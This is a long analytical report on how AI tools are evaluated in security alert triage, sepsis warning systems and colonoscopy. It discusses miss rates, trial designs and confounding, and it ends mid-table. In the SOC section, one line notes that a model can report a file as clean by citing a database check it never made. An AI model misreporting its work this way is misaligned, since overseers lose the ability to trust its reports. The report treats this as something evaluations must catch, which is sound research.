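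In the region the team examined most closely, 81% of the model's errors involved the benign positive category, mainly because analysts define it differently across SOCs and even within one. Some of these errors therefore reflect disagreement between customers over what the category means.

The more serious error is to grade a real attack as something else. Freitas and colleagues call this rare, at 2.4%, or 220 of all 9,160 incidents in the test. But customers classed only 1,149 of the incidents as real attacks, so the model misgraded 19% of the real attacks. The 19% figure is the relevant one for a SOC that wants to know how many attacks it might overlook.

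In live use, Microsoft shows a recommendation only when the model is confident enough to be right about 90% of the time, so the 19% may not apply there. As a result, the model grades only 41% of incidents. Customers responded positively to 89% of the recommendations, measured by whether they confirmed or dismissed them. But an analyst can confirm a recommendation with one click, without checking anything. Microsoft retrains the model every week on customers' grades, and some of the newer grades presumably come from analysts who had already seen a recommendation.

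Many incidents never get a grade, so the model can't be trained or tested on them. In their 2026 paper on Microsoft's threat detection agent, Freitas and Gharib report that organisations can face up to 232 incidents a day and leave 51% of them unresolved.

### Eight real tickets, timed twice

A smaller study, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026), looked at what happens when an analyst checks the tool's work each time. The tool is an assistant that searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report with a verdict. It uses an open-weight model on the SOC's own machines, so no data leaves the network. Two of the researchers, working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC, split eight real tickets between them and handled each one twice, once by hand and once with the assistant.

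They report a time saving of about 40%, but the total times in their table give 36%, and the order made a large difference:

| | By hand (min:sec) | With the assistant (min:sec) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tickets done by hand first | 63:34 | 27:45 | 56% |
| Four tickets done with the assistant first | 41:34 | 39:56 | 4% |
| All eight | 105:08 | 67:41 | 36% |

Anyone who handles a ticket for the second time already knows the answer. Because the researchers alternated the order, each method had this advantage equally often, so 36% is a fairer estimate than the result from either half alone. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate still rests on eight tickets and two people who had built the tool. The team had not yet tried the tool with the SOC's own analysts.

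The assistant's mistake on another ticket is more informative than the times. An alert warned of a database attack disguised with a command called "reverse". The assistant judged it malicious and recommended isolating the web server. The analyst told it to read the traffic, which was a request for a picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The assistant then changed its verdict, but a system allowed to act on its first answer would have taken the server offline.

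### Finding what the tool wrongly closed

The simplest check is to re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, and the work required depends on how rare attacks are. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a count by Yang and colleagues in a real SOC, where 24,000 to 134,000 alerts arrived each day and 0.01% of them came from true attacks. In a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, a tool might close 90,000, including one of the ten. Analysts would then need to recheck about 270,000 closed alerts to have a 95% chance of finding even one such mistake. At ten minutes each, that would take 45,000 hours.

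Reviewing a sample of 1,000 would take one analyst about a month. If the sample contained no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 270 alerts a day, so the SOC could not tell whether the tool was missing one attack alert a day or all ten. Sampling works much better at Sophos, where earlier filters have removed most of the noise and analysts investigate about 13% of alerts. A SOC can also draw more of its sample from closures that were close to the threshold or involved important servers, provided it weights the results.

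In blind second review, a second analyst judges the alert without seeing the tool's score or the first verdict, which guards against both the first reviewer's mistakes and the tool's influence. If each reviewer misses 12% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1.4%. In practice the errors overlap, because both analysts read the same incomplete logs. The work also needs senior staff, who are scarce. For the phishing trial, Bono had expert graders and security researchers analyse all 93 emails in depth, which would not be practical for a day's alerts.

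Because real attacks are rare, a SOC can run a harmless imitation of one and see whether the tool closes the resulting alerts. This is a small version of MITRE's staged attacks, run on the SOC's own network. Someone has to prepare the attack safely, and analysts may lose hours responding to it. Elastic, a security vendor, uses a similar method to compare language models. It plants an intrusion in a running copy of its software, records every tool each model uses and judges the answers blind. The record matters because a model can report a file as clean by citing a database check it never made.

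A test with known answers can count the real attacks a tool wrongly closes, which a closure rate does not show. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), language models reviewed alerts from an earlier detection stage and cut the false alarms from about 33 a day to three. They also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed them an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the first stage had detected had no alerts left in the queue. In the worst case, where 17 attacks were lost, a rule that allowed the model to close alerts only with high confidence recovered six of them but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

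The same researchers trained a model on some types of attack and left out ten others. It wrongly closed 11% of alerts for attack types it was trained on and 36% of alerts for the types left out. Any tool that learns from past decisions may have this weakness. For example, AACT assigns an investigation rate of zero to a category that is new to a customer, the same rate as for a category that analysts always dismiss. It also has separate inputs for how new an alert is, which may compensate, but Turcotte and colleagues do not report a miss rate for new categories.

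The last check is to trace each discovered breach back to the alerts that came before it. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on another triage system, cites the breach of the retailer Target, where security software had raised alerts that went unnoticed among irrelevant ones. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. Attackers had hidden malicious code in 3CX's business phone app, and some customers took the first warnings for false alarms.

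Tracing takes little work per breach, but the SOC has to keep its closed alerts, with their scores and the model version, for a long time because breaches are slow to surface. *CORTEX* cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain one. Breaches are also few, and those that nobody discovers are not counted. Sophos has used both tracing and sampling. It learned of AACT's two missed events from later reports and traced them to the mislabelled alerts. Turcotte and colleagues do not describe planted attacks or blind second review in the live system.

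Of these checks, only a planted attack can reveal that an alert failed to fire. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes how SOC staff narrow a noisy detection rule so that it stops producing certain false alarms. The change is permanent, and a real attack that fits the exclusion will produce no alert, so reviewers who sample closed alerts won't find it.

### Agents that investigate on their own

Newer products, called autonomous SOC agents, do more than AACT. They plan an investigation, search the logs, reach a verdict and, in some products, close the alert. Much of the published evidence about these agents comes from prepared tests. In *SIR-Bench*, an agent caught 461 of 475 real attacks but also flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases as attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the full report on the Dropzone AI experiment, used simulated scenarios and found that investigations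 were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate with the tool.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that 99.3% of the alerts its agent dismissed were harmless. The agent dismissed about 1,000 of 1,247 alerts, so about seven of those it dismissed came from attacks. Three of these were the test's only alerts about an attacker probing which services a machine runs. A rate of 99.3% is good for this test because nearly a fifth of its alerts came from attacks, but in the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, a tool that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time.

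Microsoft's threat detection agent has the largest published record from live use, although the figures are the vendor's own and the agent looks for missed attacks rather than closing alerts. A typical investigation takes 28 minutes and costs about $2 in model use. Based on customers' grades, the agent's PPV was about 80%. Freitas and Gharib report 73% for the first stage of an attack, when there is least evidence, and 81% for the later stages. They reviewed the false alarms by hand and attributed some to ambiguous customer feedback, so the labels were part of the problem here too.

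There is little independent field evidence from 2026. OODA Loop (2026) reports that two security leaders, one at a large food manufacturer and one at a financial company, each tried AI in their own SOC for six months and presented their conclusions at the RSAC conference. A working SOC is the right setting and six months is a reasonable length, but the report gives no miss rate. No independent study published by early December appears to have counted the real attacks among the alerts that an autonomous agent closed in a working SOC.

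Surveys are more common, and their results depend on who asks and how. The Hacker News (2026) describes a survey of about 200 SOCs for the SOC-CMM maturity report, in which 10% of respondents said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and 71% said some value or none. Rapid7, which sells such tools, commissioned a survey of 500 security professionals, and 97% reported positive outcomes (*AI is Working in the SOC*, 2026). Both results could be accurate, since "some value" is a positive outcome. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. None of these percentages measures missed attacks, which most respondents would have had no way to count.

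## Sepsis alerts and patient deaths: what hospital studies found

Hospitals know which of their patients died, whereas a security operations center (SOC) may never learn which attacks it missed. Researchers can therefore test whether a sepsis alert saves lives, but few have. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured anything beyond accuracy. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's alert in another health system and reported AUCs of 0.91 to 0.96 in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, but they did not examine whether patients would do better with it.

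Four larger or better-designed studies counted deaths. Two tested machine-learning alerts, TREWS from Johns Hopkins University and COMPOSER from the University of California San Diego. A trial in Cleveland used Epic's model, and a Saudi trial, SCREEN, used a simple rule.

| | Setting | Patients | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Five US hospitals | 6,877 with sepsis | Clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, or did not | 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation, after adjustment |
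| COMPOSER | Two emergency departments in San Diego | 6,217 with sepsis | After the alert's introduction, against a forecast from earlier data | 9.5%, against a forecast of 11.4% |
| Cleveland | One emergency department | 598 with an alert | Alert visible or hidden, at random | 6.0% against 9.9% within 28 days (could be chance) |
| SCREEN | 43 wards in five Saudi hospitals | 60,055 admissions | Alert visible or hidden, with wards switching in random order | 3.2% against 3.1%, but 15% lower after adjustment |

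The death rates differ so much between rows partly because SCREEN counted everyone admitted to a ward, most of whom never had sepsis.

### TREWS: prompt and slow responses

When TREWS flags a patient, a clinician opens a page in the record system and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

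*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) examined patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a 3.3 percentage point lower risk of dying in hospital than those without prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply about 14 deaths per 100 patients with prompt confirmation and 18 per 100 without it.

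All of these patients had a visible alert. The clinician's response decided which group each patient joined, and that response depends on the patient. Someone with a high fever and an infected wound is easy to confirm. An elderly patient who is merely confused is harder, and may also be more likely to die. In this imaginary example, neither the alert nor the response has any effect on survival:

| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
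|---|---|---|
| Clear cases (10% die) | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Unclear cases (20% die) | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| All | 600 patients, 80 deaths (13.3%) | 400 patients, 70 deaths (17.5%) |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut the death rate by 4.2 points only because clinicians confirmed the clear cases sooner. That reduction is larger than Adams and colleagues found.

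A doctor's workload can have the same effect. A doctor with six patients will probably answer an alert sooner than a doctor with sixteen, and will also have more time to check on a scan or notice a fall in blood pressure. The first doctor's patients would do better even if nobody had opened the alert. The bias can also make fast responses look less helpful than they are, if clinicians respond fastest to patients who are visibly close to collapse.

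Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. In the example, comparing clear cases only with other clear cases would remove the false benefit entirely. Leaving out patients who already had antibiotics was also sensible, because the alert could hardly speed up their treatment. The reduction in deaths was larger, at 4.5 percentage points, among patients whom TREWS had rated as high risk, which makes sense if delay harms them most.

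These are good reasons to take the result seriously, but the adjustment can use only what is in the record, which includes blood pressure and laboratory results but seldom how puzzling the patient seemed or how busy the doctor was. In a companion paper, Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians in emergency departments, and those who had used the alert before, were more likely to confirm it for patients with sepsis. So the two groups of patients differed in who was treating them as well as in how ill they were. The researchers also found that patients with prompt confirmation had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner. This is consistent with a real benefit, but patients with obvious sepsis would get antibiotics sooner anyway.

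Even a perfect adjustment would estimate only the benefit of recognising sepsis promptly once an alert has fired. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know whether having the alerts would reduce deaths. Some clinicians who promptly confirmed an alert would have recognised sepsis without it, but the study included no patients without an alert, so it can't show how many. Adams and colleagues called their result an association, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the study as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

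A hospital that cannot randomise can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. This is better than sorting patients by the clinician's response, because the two groups should be nearly identical apart from the alert. Gallo and colleagues made this comparison for Epic's general deterioration score, whose alerts prompted a nurse and doctor to meet. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that the need to escalate care fell by 10.4 points. The method estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, not for the sickest.

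### COMPOSER: deaths against a forecast

COMPOSER estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. If the patient's data differ too much from its training data, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score, which reduces false alarms. A nurse sees the alert and can message the doctor from the same screen. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared the first 145 days of live use of a sepsis alert with the 705 days before. They used the earlier period to forecast what share of septic patients would have died without the alert, allowing for the season, the number of visits, Covid-19 infections and the patients' age and illness. The forecast death rate was 11.4% and the actual rate was 9.5%. The difference of 1.9 points (95% interval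 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 fewer deaths than forecast over the five months.

The death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before the alert. The other 1.1 points of the estimated reduction come from the forecast that deaths would rise. Some rise was reasonable to expect because the alert went live in December and septic patients do worse in winter. But the only earlier winter months in the data were in 2021 and 2022, during the pandemic, and they may be a poor guide to a normal winter even after adjusting for Covid-19.

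The number of septic patients also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. One explanation is that winter brought more sepsis and the alert saved some of the extra patients. Another is that the alert led staff to test and treat milder cases, which then counted as sepsis and lowered the death rate without saving anyone. The patients' median organ-failure scores and lactate levels were the same before and after, which is evidence against the second explanation, though a modest change might not show up in a median.

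Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves more disadvantaged patients. Staff there may have had more room to improve, or the result may be partly chance.

The researchers suggest that the alert saved lives by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. After adjustment, patients whose nurse chose "will notify MD immediately" got antibiotics about 20 hours earlier than patients whose nurse closed the alert without answering. But patients whose nurse recorded that treatment was already under way had almost the same advantage, 19 hours. The nurse's answer therefore seems to reflect mainly differences between the patients, and the TREWS comparison has the same weakness. This doesn't affect the estimate of deaths, because the before-and-after result doesn't depend on the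 nurses' answers, but it removes much of the support for the claim that earlier antibiotics saved lives.

### Cleveland: the same alert, shown or hidden

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that avoided these problems by randomising patients. It ran in the emergency department of the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland between August and December 2019. The Epic model scored every patient, and the last digit of an internal patient number determined whether staff would see an alert. For half of the patients, a high score put a flag on the department's patient board and notified a pharmacist. For the other half, the software recorded the alert without showing it to staff.

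Both groups consist of patients who reached the threshold, whatever the staff did next. Clinicians could not affect which group a patient was in, and a quiet shift would help both groups equally.

Patients with a visible alert got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for patients without one. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). Both differences were statistically significant. The use of antibiotics and fluids did not increase, although the hospital had feared it might.

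*Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a slide talk by the trial's lead researcher (Tarabichi, 2021), reports that 17 of 285 patients with a visible alert died within 28 days, compared with 31 of 313 without one. The death rate was 3.9 percentage points lower with the alert, a larger reduction than in either of the studies above, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points lower to slightly higher. A trial would need about 1,500 patients, two and a half times as many as this one had, to detect a difference of this size reliably. Case Western Reserve University nevertheless announced that the alert had been "shown to improve survival rates".

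The trial used the version of the Epic model that later performed badly at Michigan. In Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Tarabichi said that an accuracy study measures how well the model performs, while a trial tests whether physicians do better with it. The distinction is fair, because a mediocre alert can still help if it is sometimes early and somebody acts on it. MetroHealth had run the model silently for nine months before the trial and found that the alert came before antibiotics 54% of the time, so acting on it could have led to earlier treatment in those cases.

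Part of the gain probably came from the pharmacist. The median time from alert to antibiotic order was 0.6 hours with a visible alert and 1.4 hours without one, and the time from order to administration was 0.4 hours rather than 0.7. A pharmacist who is expecting an order can speed up delivery after the doctor places it, which a prediction alone cannot do. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

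The same staff also treated both groups, so if a few alerts made doctors more watchful for sepsis in everyone, the trial would underestimate the benefit. Randomising clinicians instead of patients would reduce this problem.

### SCREEN: a simple rule, ward by ward

SCREEN used a rule called qSOFA, which is simple enough to apply by hand. A patient gets one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness, and two points within 12 hours trigger an alert. Under the plan described in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), the software prompted the nurse to contact the medical team and the doctor to record whether the patient had sepsis. The nurse in charge of the ward got a message on a mobile device.

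The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order. Alerts were hidden on all wards at first, then became visible on another five wards every two months, although the pandemic stretched two of these periods to three months. This design suits a hospital that plans to introduce a tool everywhere, because the hospital only has to agree to a random order.

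The random order prevents the keenest or best-staffed wards from going first. Researchers can also compare each ward with itself before and after the switch, so lasting differences between wards matter less. But the order can't remove the effect of time. Most admissions with hidden alerts come early in such a trial and most with visible alerts come late, so anything else that changes over those months gets mixed up with the alert. In this imaginary trial, a pandemic arrives halfway through:

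| | Alerts hidden | Alerts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Early months | 8,000 admissions, 200 deaths (2.5%) | 2,000 admissions, 40 deaths (2.0%) |
| Later months | 2,000 admissions, 80 deaths (4.0%) | 8,000 admissions, 256 deaths (3.2%) |
| Total | 10,000 admissions, 280 deaths (2.8%) | 10,000 admissions, 296 deaths (3.0%) |

The alert cuts deaths by a fifth in each period, but it looks slightly harmful when the two periods are combined. Researchers have to compare wards within the same period to find the benefit, which they do with a statistical model.

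The SCREEN trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021. The trial-appraisal site Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients in the group with visible alerts had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the group without them. Crude death rates were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for period and ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or one death avoided for every 206 patients screened.

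Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* points out that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. The article also dismisses the benefit as minuscule, largely because the crude death rates were so close. That objection fails because crude rates are the wrong comparison for this trial's design.

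The small number of extra treatments is another reason to doubt the size of the effect. One death avoided per 206 patients comes to about 143 over the trial, or 3.3 for every 100 patients who set off a visible alert. Compared with the hidden-alert group, only about eight more in every 100 got fluids within 12 hours, and about nine more got new antibiotics during their stay. To account for all the avoided deaths, about one in five of those extra treatments would have had to save a life. Earlier treatment and closer observation may have saved other patients, but an effect of 15% still looks high.

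The adjusted results also show more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more new dialysis and more gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on. Sensible Medicine sees these as signs of overtreatment. That is plausible for the gut infections, but kidney failure and cardiac arrest are also common in severe Covid-19, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the pandemic's effect. Any remaining effect would make the alert look worse than it was. However, if the model's trend was wrong for one outcome, its estimate for deaths is less trustworthy too.

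### The model, the prompt and the response

SCREEN's adjusted 15% reduction in deaths is close to the 17% for COMPOSER and 19% for TREWS, although its alert used three bedside measurements and no machine learning. If all three results are real, much of the benefit may come from getting someone to check the patient. The alert in SCREEN came with training, a dashboard for each ward and feedback every two weeks, which may have contributed as much as the alert itself.

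Subtracting the three percentages doesn't show what a model adds, because they apply to different patients. SCREEN's percentage covers all deaths on the wards. If the alert prevented only deaths from sepsis, it must have cut those by well over 15%, which suggests that either the rule is remarkably effective or the estimate is too high.

A model could still help by finding patients whom a rule misses. Before the Cleveland trial, Tarabichi compared Epic's score with older rules. Among patients with suspected infection who later died or spent three days in intensive care, Epic's score flagged 89.5% and qSOFA flagged 53.6%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The gap is large, although the qSOFA figure came from another study with different patients.

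Only a trial in which staff respond to alerts the same way in both groups can show whether better detection saves more lives. Arabi and colleagues cite one small example from two intensive care units, where one group had a rule-based alert and the other had the same alert plus a machine-learning algorithm. The death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower with the algorithm. The trial had 142 patients, so the difference amounts to about nine deaths, and hardly any treatment in intensive care reduces deaths by that much. This is too little evidence to choose a model over a rule.

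Recent studies suggest that a model and a visible alert are not enough by themselves. Scott and colleagues tested a machine-learning alert for septic shock in a randomised stepped-wedge trial. According to the 2026 review that describes Gallo's study, 39.0% of patients got early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it, and the alert had no material effect on shock. In a Thai trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a machine-learning alert raised the share of septic patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, so any effect on deaths would probably be small. Staff have less to gain from an alert when they already treat most patients within an hour, as they did in this trial.

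*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 Korean study of hospitals that introduced a tool at different times, had a more hopeful result. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 6.7% of patients died with the tool and 9.8% without it, a reduction of 22% after adjustment. The tool predicts cardiac arrest, so it may have helped by drawing attention to any patient who was getting worse. But there was no clear change in how soon doctors stepped up antibiotics or began critical care, so it isn't clear why fewer patients died. As in SCREEN, other changes over time could also have affected the result.

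*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Tarabichi notes that most research on these systems compares the periods before and after they were introduced, and that deaths from sepsis tend to fall over time anyway. Pooling studies that share this bias makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

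A hospital group could test what the model adds by giving some wards a rule and others a model, with the same training and the same nurse to call. But if the rule really cuts ward deaths by 15% and a model would cut the remaining deaths by another 10%, the trial would need about 55,000 admissions in each group, and more still because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

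## AI in colonoscopy: trial results, routine use and doctors' skill

While few sepsis alerts have been tested in a randomised trial, AI for colonoscopy has been tested in more than 40. Together, the colonoscopy trials show a clear benefit. Studies closer to routine care have often found smaller gains or none, and a 2025 Polish study suggested that doctors who get used to the tool become worse at working without it.

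### The tool and the adenoma detection rate

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing it back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if not removed. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining. The doctor then decides whether the box marks an adenoma, a harmless polyp or a fold of normal tissue. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it doesn't help a doctor who withdraws too fast or leaves part of the lining out of view.

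Researchers usually judge the tool by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This is a fairly good process measure because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. One weakness is that it counts a colonoscopy the same whether the doctor finds one adenoma or five.

Another weakness matters more for AI, because software could raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If software raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already on the screen, a higher rate may no longer mean fewer cancers.

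### What the pooled trials found

In 44 randomised trials pooled by Soleymanjahi and colleagues in 2024, doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI software and 36.7% without it, according to the review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. In some of the trials, doctors examined each patient twice in a row and found that the first examination had missed 16.1% of adenomas with the software and 35.3% without it. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients, found that the gain varied by product. The detection rate rose by 26% in relative terms with Olympus's ENDO-AID and by 15% with Medtronic's GI Genius.

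MDedge reported that in an earlier analysis by Hassan and colleagues, the software mainly helped doctors find adenomas of 5 mm or less. It did not increase detection of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. Hassan expected this because doctors can easily see larger adenomas without the software. Doctors using the software also removed more harmless polyps, 0.52 per colonoscopy compared with 0.34 without it. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* describes a trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, in which doctors found advanced growths or cancer in 34.8% of patients when they used the software and 34.6% when they did not.

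Finding more small adenomas can also lead to more follow-up. In a Taiwanese trial (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*), the only significant gain was among patients with a positive stool test. This gain came from tiny adenomas and led to earlier repeat examinations under US guidelines.

No trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers or deaths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that current guidance does not definitively recommend for or against routine use, partly for that reason. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from an American analysis of health records, in which the rate of interval cancers (those that appear before the next colonoscopy is due) was about half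 that under earlier practice. But cameras and technique may also have improved over those years. Small adenomas usually take years to become cancer, if they ever do, so finding more of them is unlikely to explain such a large drop so soon.

### Smaller gains in ordinary care

Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, randomised patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada and found almost no difference in detection with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reported a similar result at five outpatient centres, where all ten doctors had more than ten years' experience. A trial with 1,373 patients, reported in the conference collection *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, also had a similar result, with doctors who already had a high detection rate. *Exploring the influence of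 endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* used records of 17,604 routine procedures and found a small gain in detection with AI.

The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), used records of about 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with GI Genius and compared them with 97 others. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

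| Study | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points (approximate 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 pooled trials | 36.7% | 44.7% | 8 (6 to 10) |
| Seven hospitals, 497 patients | 37.7% | 38.4% | 1 (−8 to 9) |
| Five outpatient centres, 914 patients | 32.9% | 34.5% | 2 (−5 to 8) |
| High-detection trial, 1,373 patients | 53.9% | 54.7% | 1 (−4 to 6) |
| Routine records, 17,604 procedures | 27.3% | 29.5% | 2 (1 to 4) |
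| Veterans, after allowing for each group's starting rate | 51.1% | 54.9% | 5 (3.5 to 6) |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The three smaller trials found no significant gain, but none was large enough to rule out the 5-point gain found in the Veterans study. A gain of 4 or 5 points would be consistent with most of the results in the table. That is about half the gain in the pooled trials, but it would still be worth having if the extra adenomas matter.

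The same applies to the best-known negative result, a 2024 meta-analysis by Harsh Patel and colleagues of eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients. The detection rate was 44% with the software and 38% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Results varied so much between the studies that the pooled estimate, a relative gain of 11%, is compatible with anything from a 3% loss to a 28% gain. That range includes both no effect and the 21% relative gain in the randomised trials, so the meta-analysis does not establish whether the software improved detection.

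Doctors are poorly placed to judge how the tool affects their own detection rate. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that nearly 78% of 124 surveyed doctors from the Veterans study liked using the tool. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 40% saw no effect on their own detection rate. A gain of 5 percentage points means finding adenomas in one more patient out of every 20, which few people would notice without counting.

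### Why the trials and routine use differ

Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap, and have tested some of them better than others.

Doctors in a trial can see the boxes, so they know which group a patient is in. Being watched may make them more careful, but that should raise detection in both groups and leave the software less to add. The measured benefit would be too large only if doctors tried harder with the software than without it. Some may have done so, since in many trials the examining doctors were also authors of the paper. Patel's team argued in MDedge that routine care removes the pressure to demonstrate a benefit. Nobody can test this directly, because a doctor can't use the boxes without seeing them. However, doctors in the three smaller trials in the table also knew which group each patient was in, and those trials found little or no gain.

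Enthusiastic volunteers could also have inflated the early results. The Veterans study assigned the tool to facilities at random and found a smaller gain than the pooled trials, which is consistent with this explanation. But its patients were mostly men with a high rate of adenomas, so the two figures differ for other reasons too, and the effect of enthusiastic volunteers remains largely untested.

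The tool's average effect shrinks if doctors sometimes switch it off. Software that adds 8 points when on would add only 4 at a hospital that uses it for half of its patients. In The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe*, Patel's team suggested that under-use might explain their result. About three-quarters of the veterans' doctors said they used the tool in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, but the study had no record of use for each procedure. The study of 17,604 procedures compared those done with and without the software, so under-use cannot explain the small gain in that study.

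Norwegian data also suggest that under-use is not the full explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to keep GI Genius on throughout the inspection. Six experienced doctors still found no more polyps with it than before. They may have ignored the boxes. Some disliked the tool's sound signal, and half the doctors in the American survey complained of too many false alerts. To find out, researchers would have to compare recordings of the boxes with what the doctors examined and removed.

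Confounding can bias the non-randomised studies in either direction. If doctors switch the software on mainly for patients they think are likely to have adenomas, it will look better than it is, and if they use it mainly when the bowel is hard to inspect, it will look worse. The Veterans study, which avoided this problem by choosing facilities at random, found a clear gain. This is the best evidence that some earlier studies missed a real effect because of confounding or small numbers.

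The evidence on which doctors benefit is contradictory. In Norway, only the less experienced doctors improved. In the Veterans study, doctors improved by a similar amount whatever their starting detection rate, including those who already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients. Dominitz had expected the weaker performers to gain more.

### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

All these studies compare results with and without the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether getting used to the tool changes how doctors perform when it is off.

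Four Polish centres introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were learning to use the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

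| | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards, tool off | Afterwards, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With an adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

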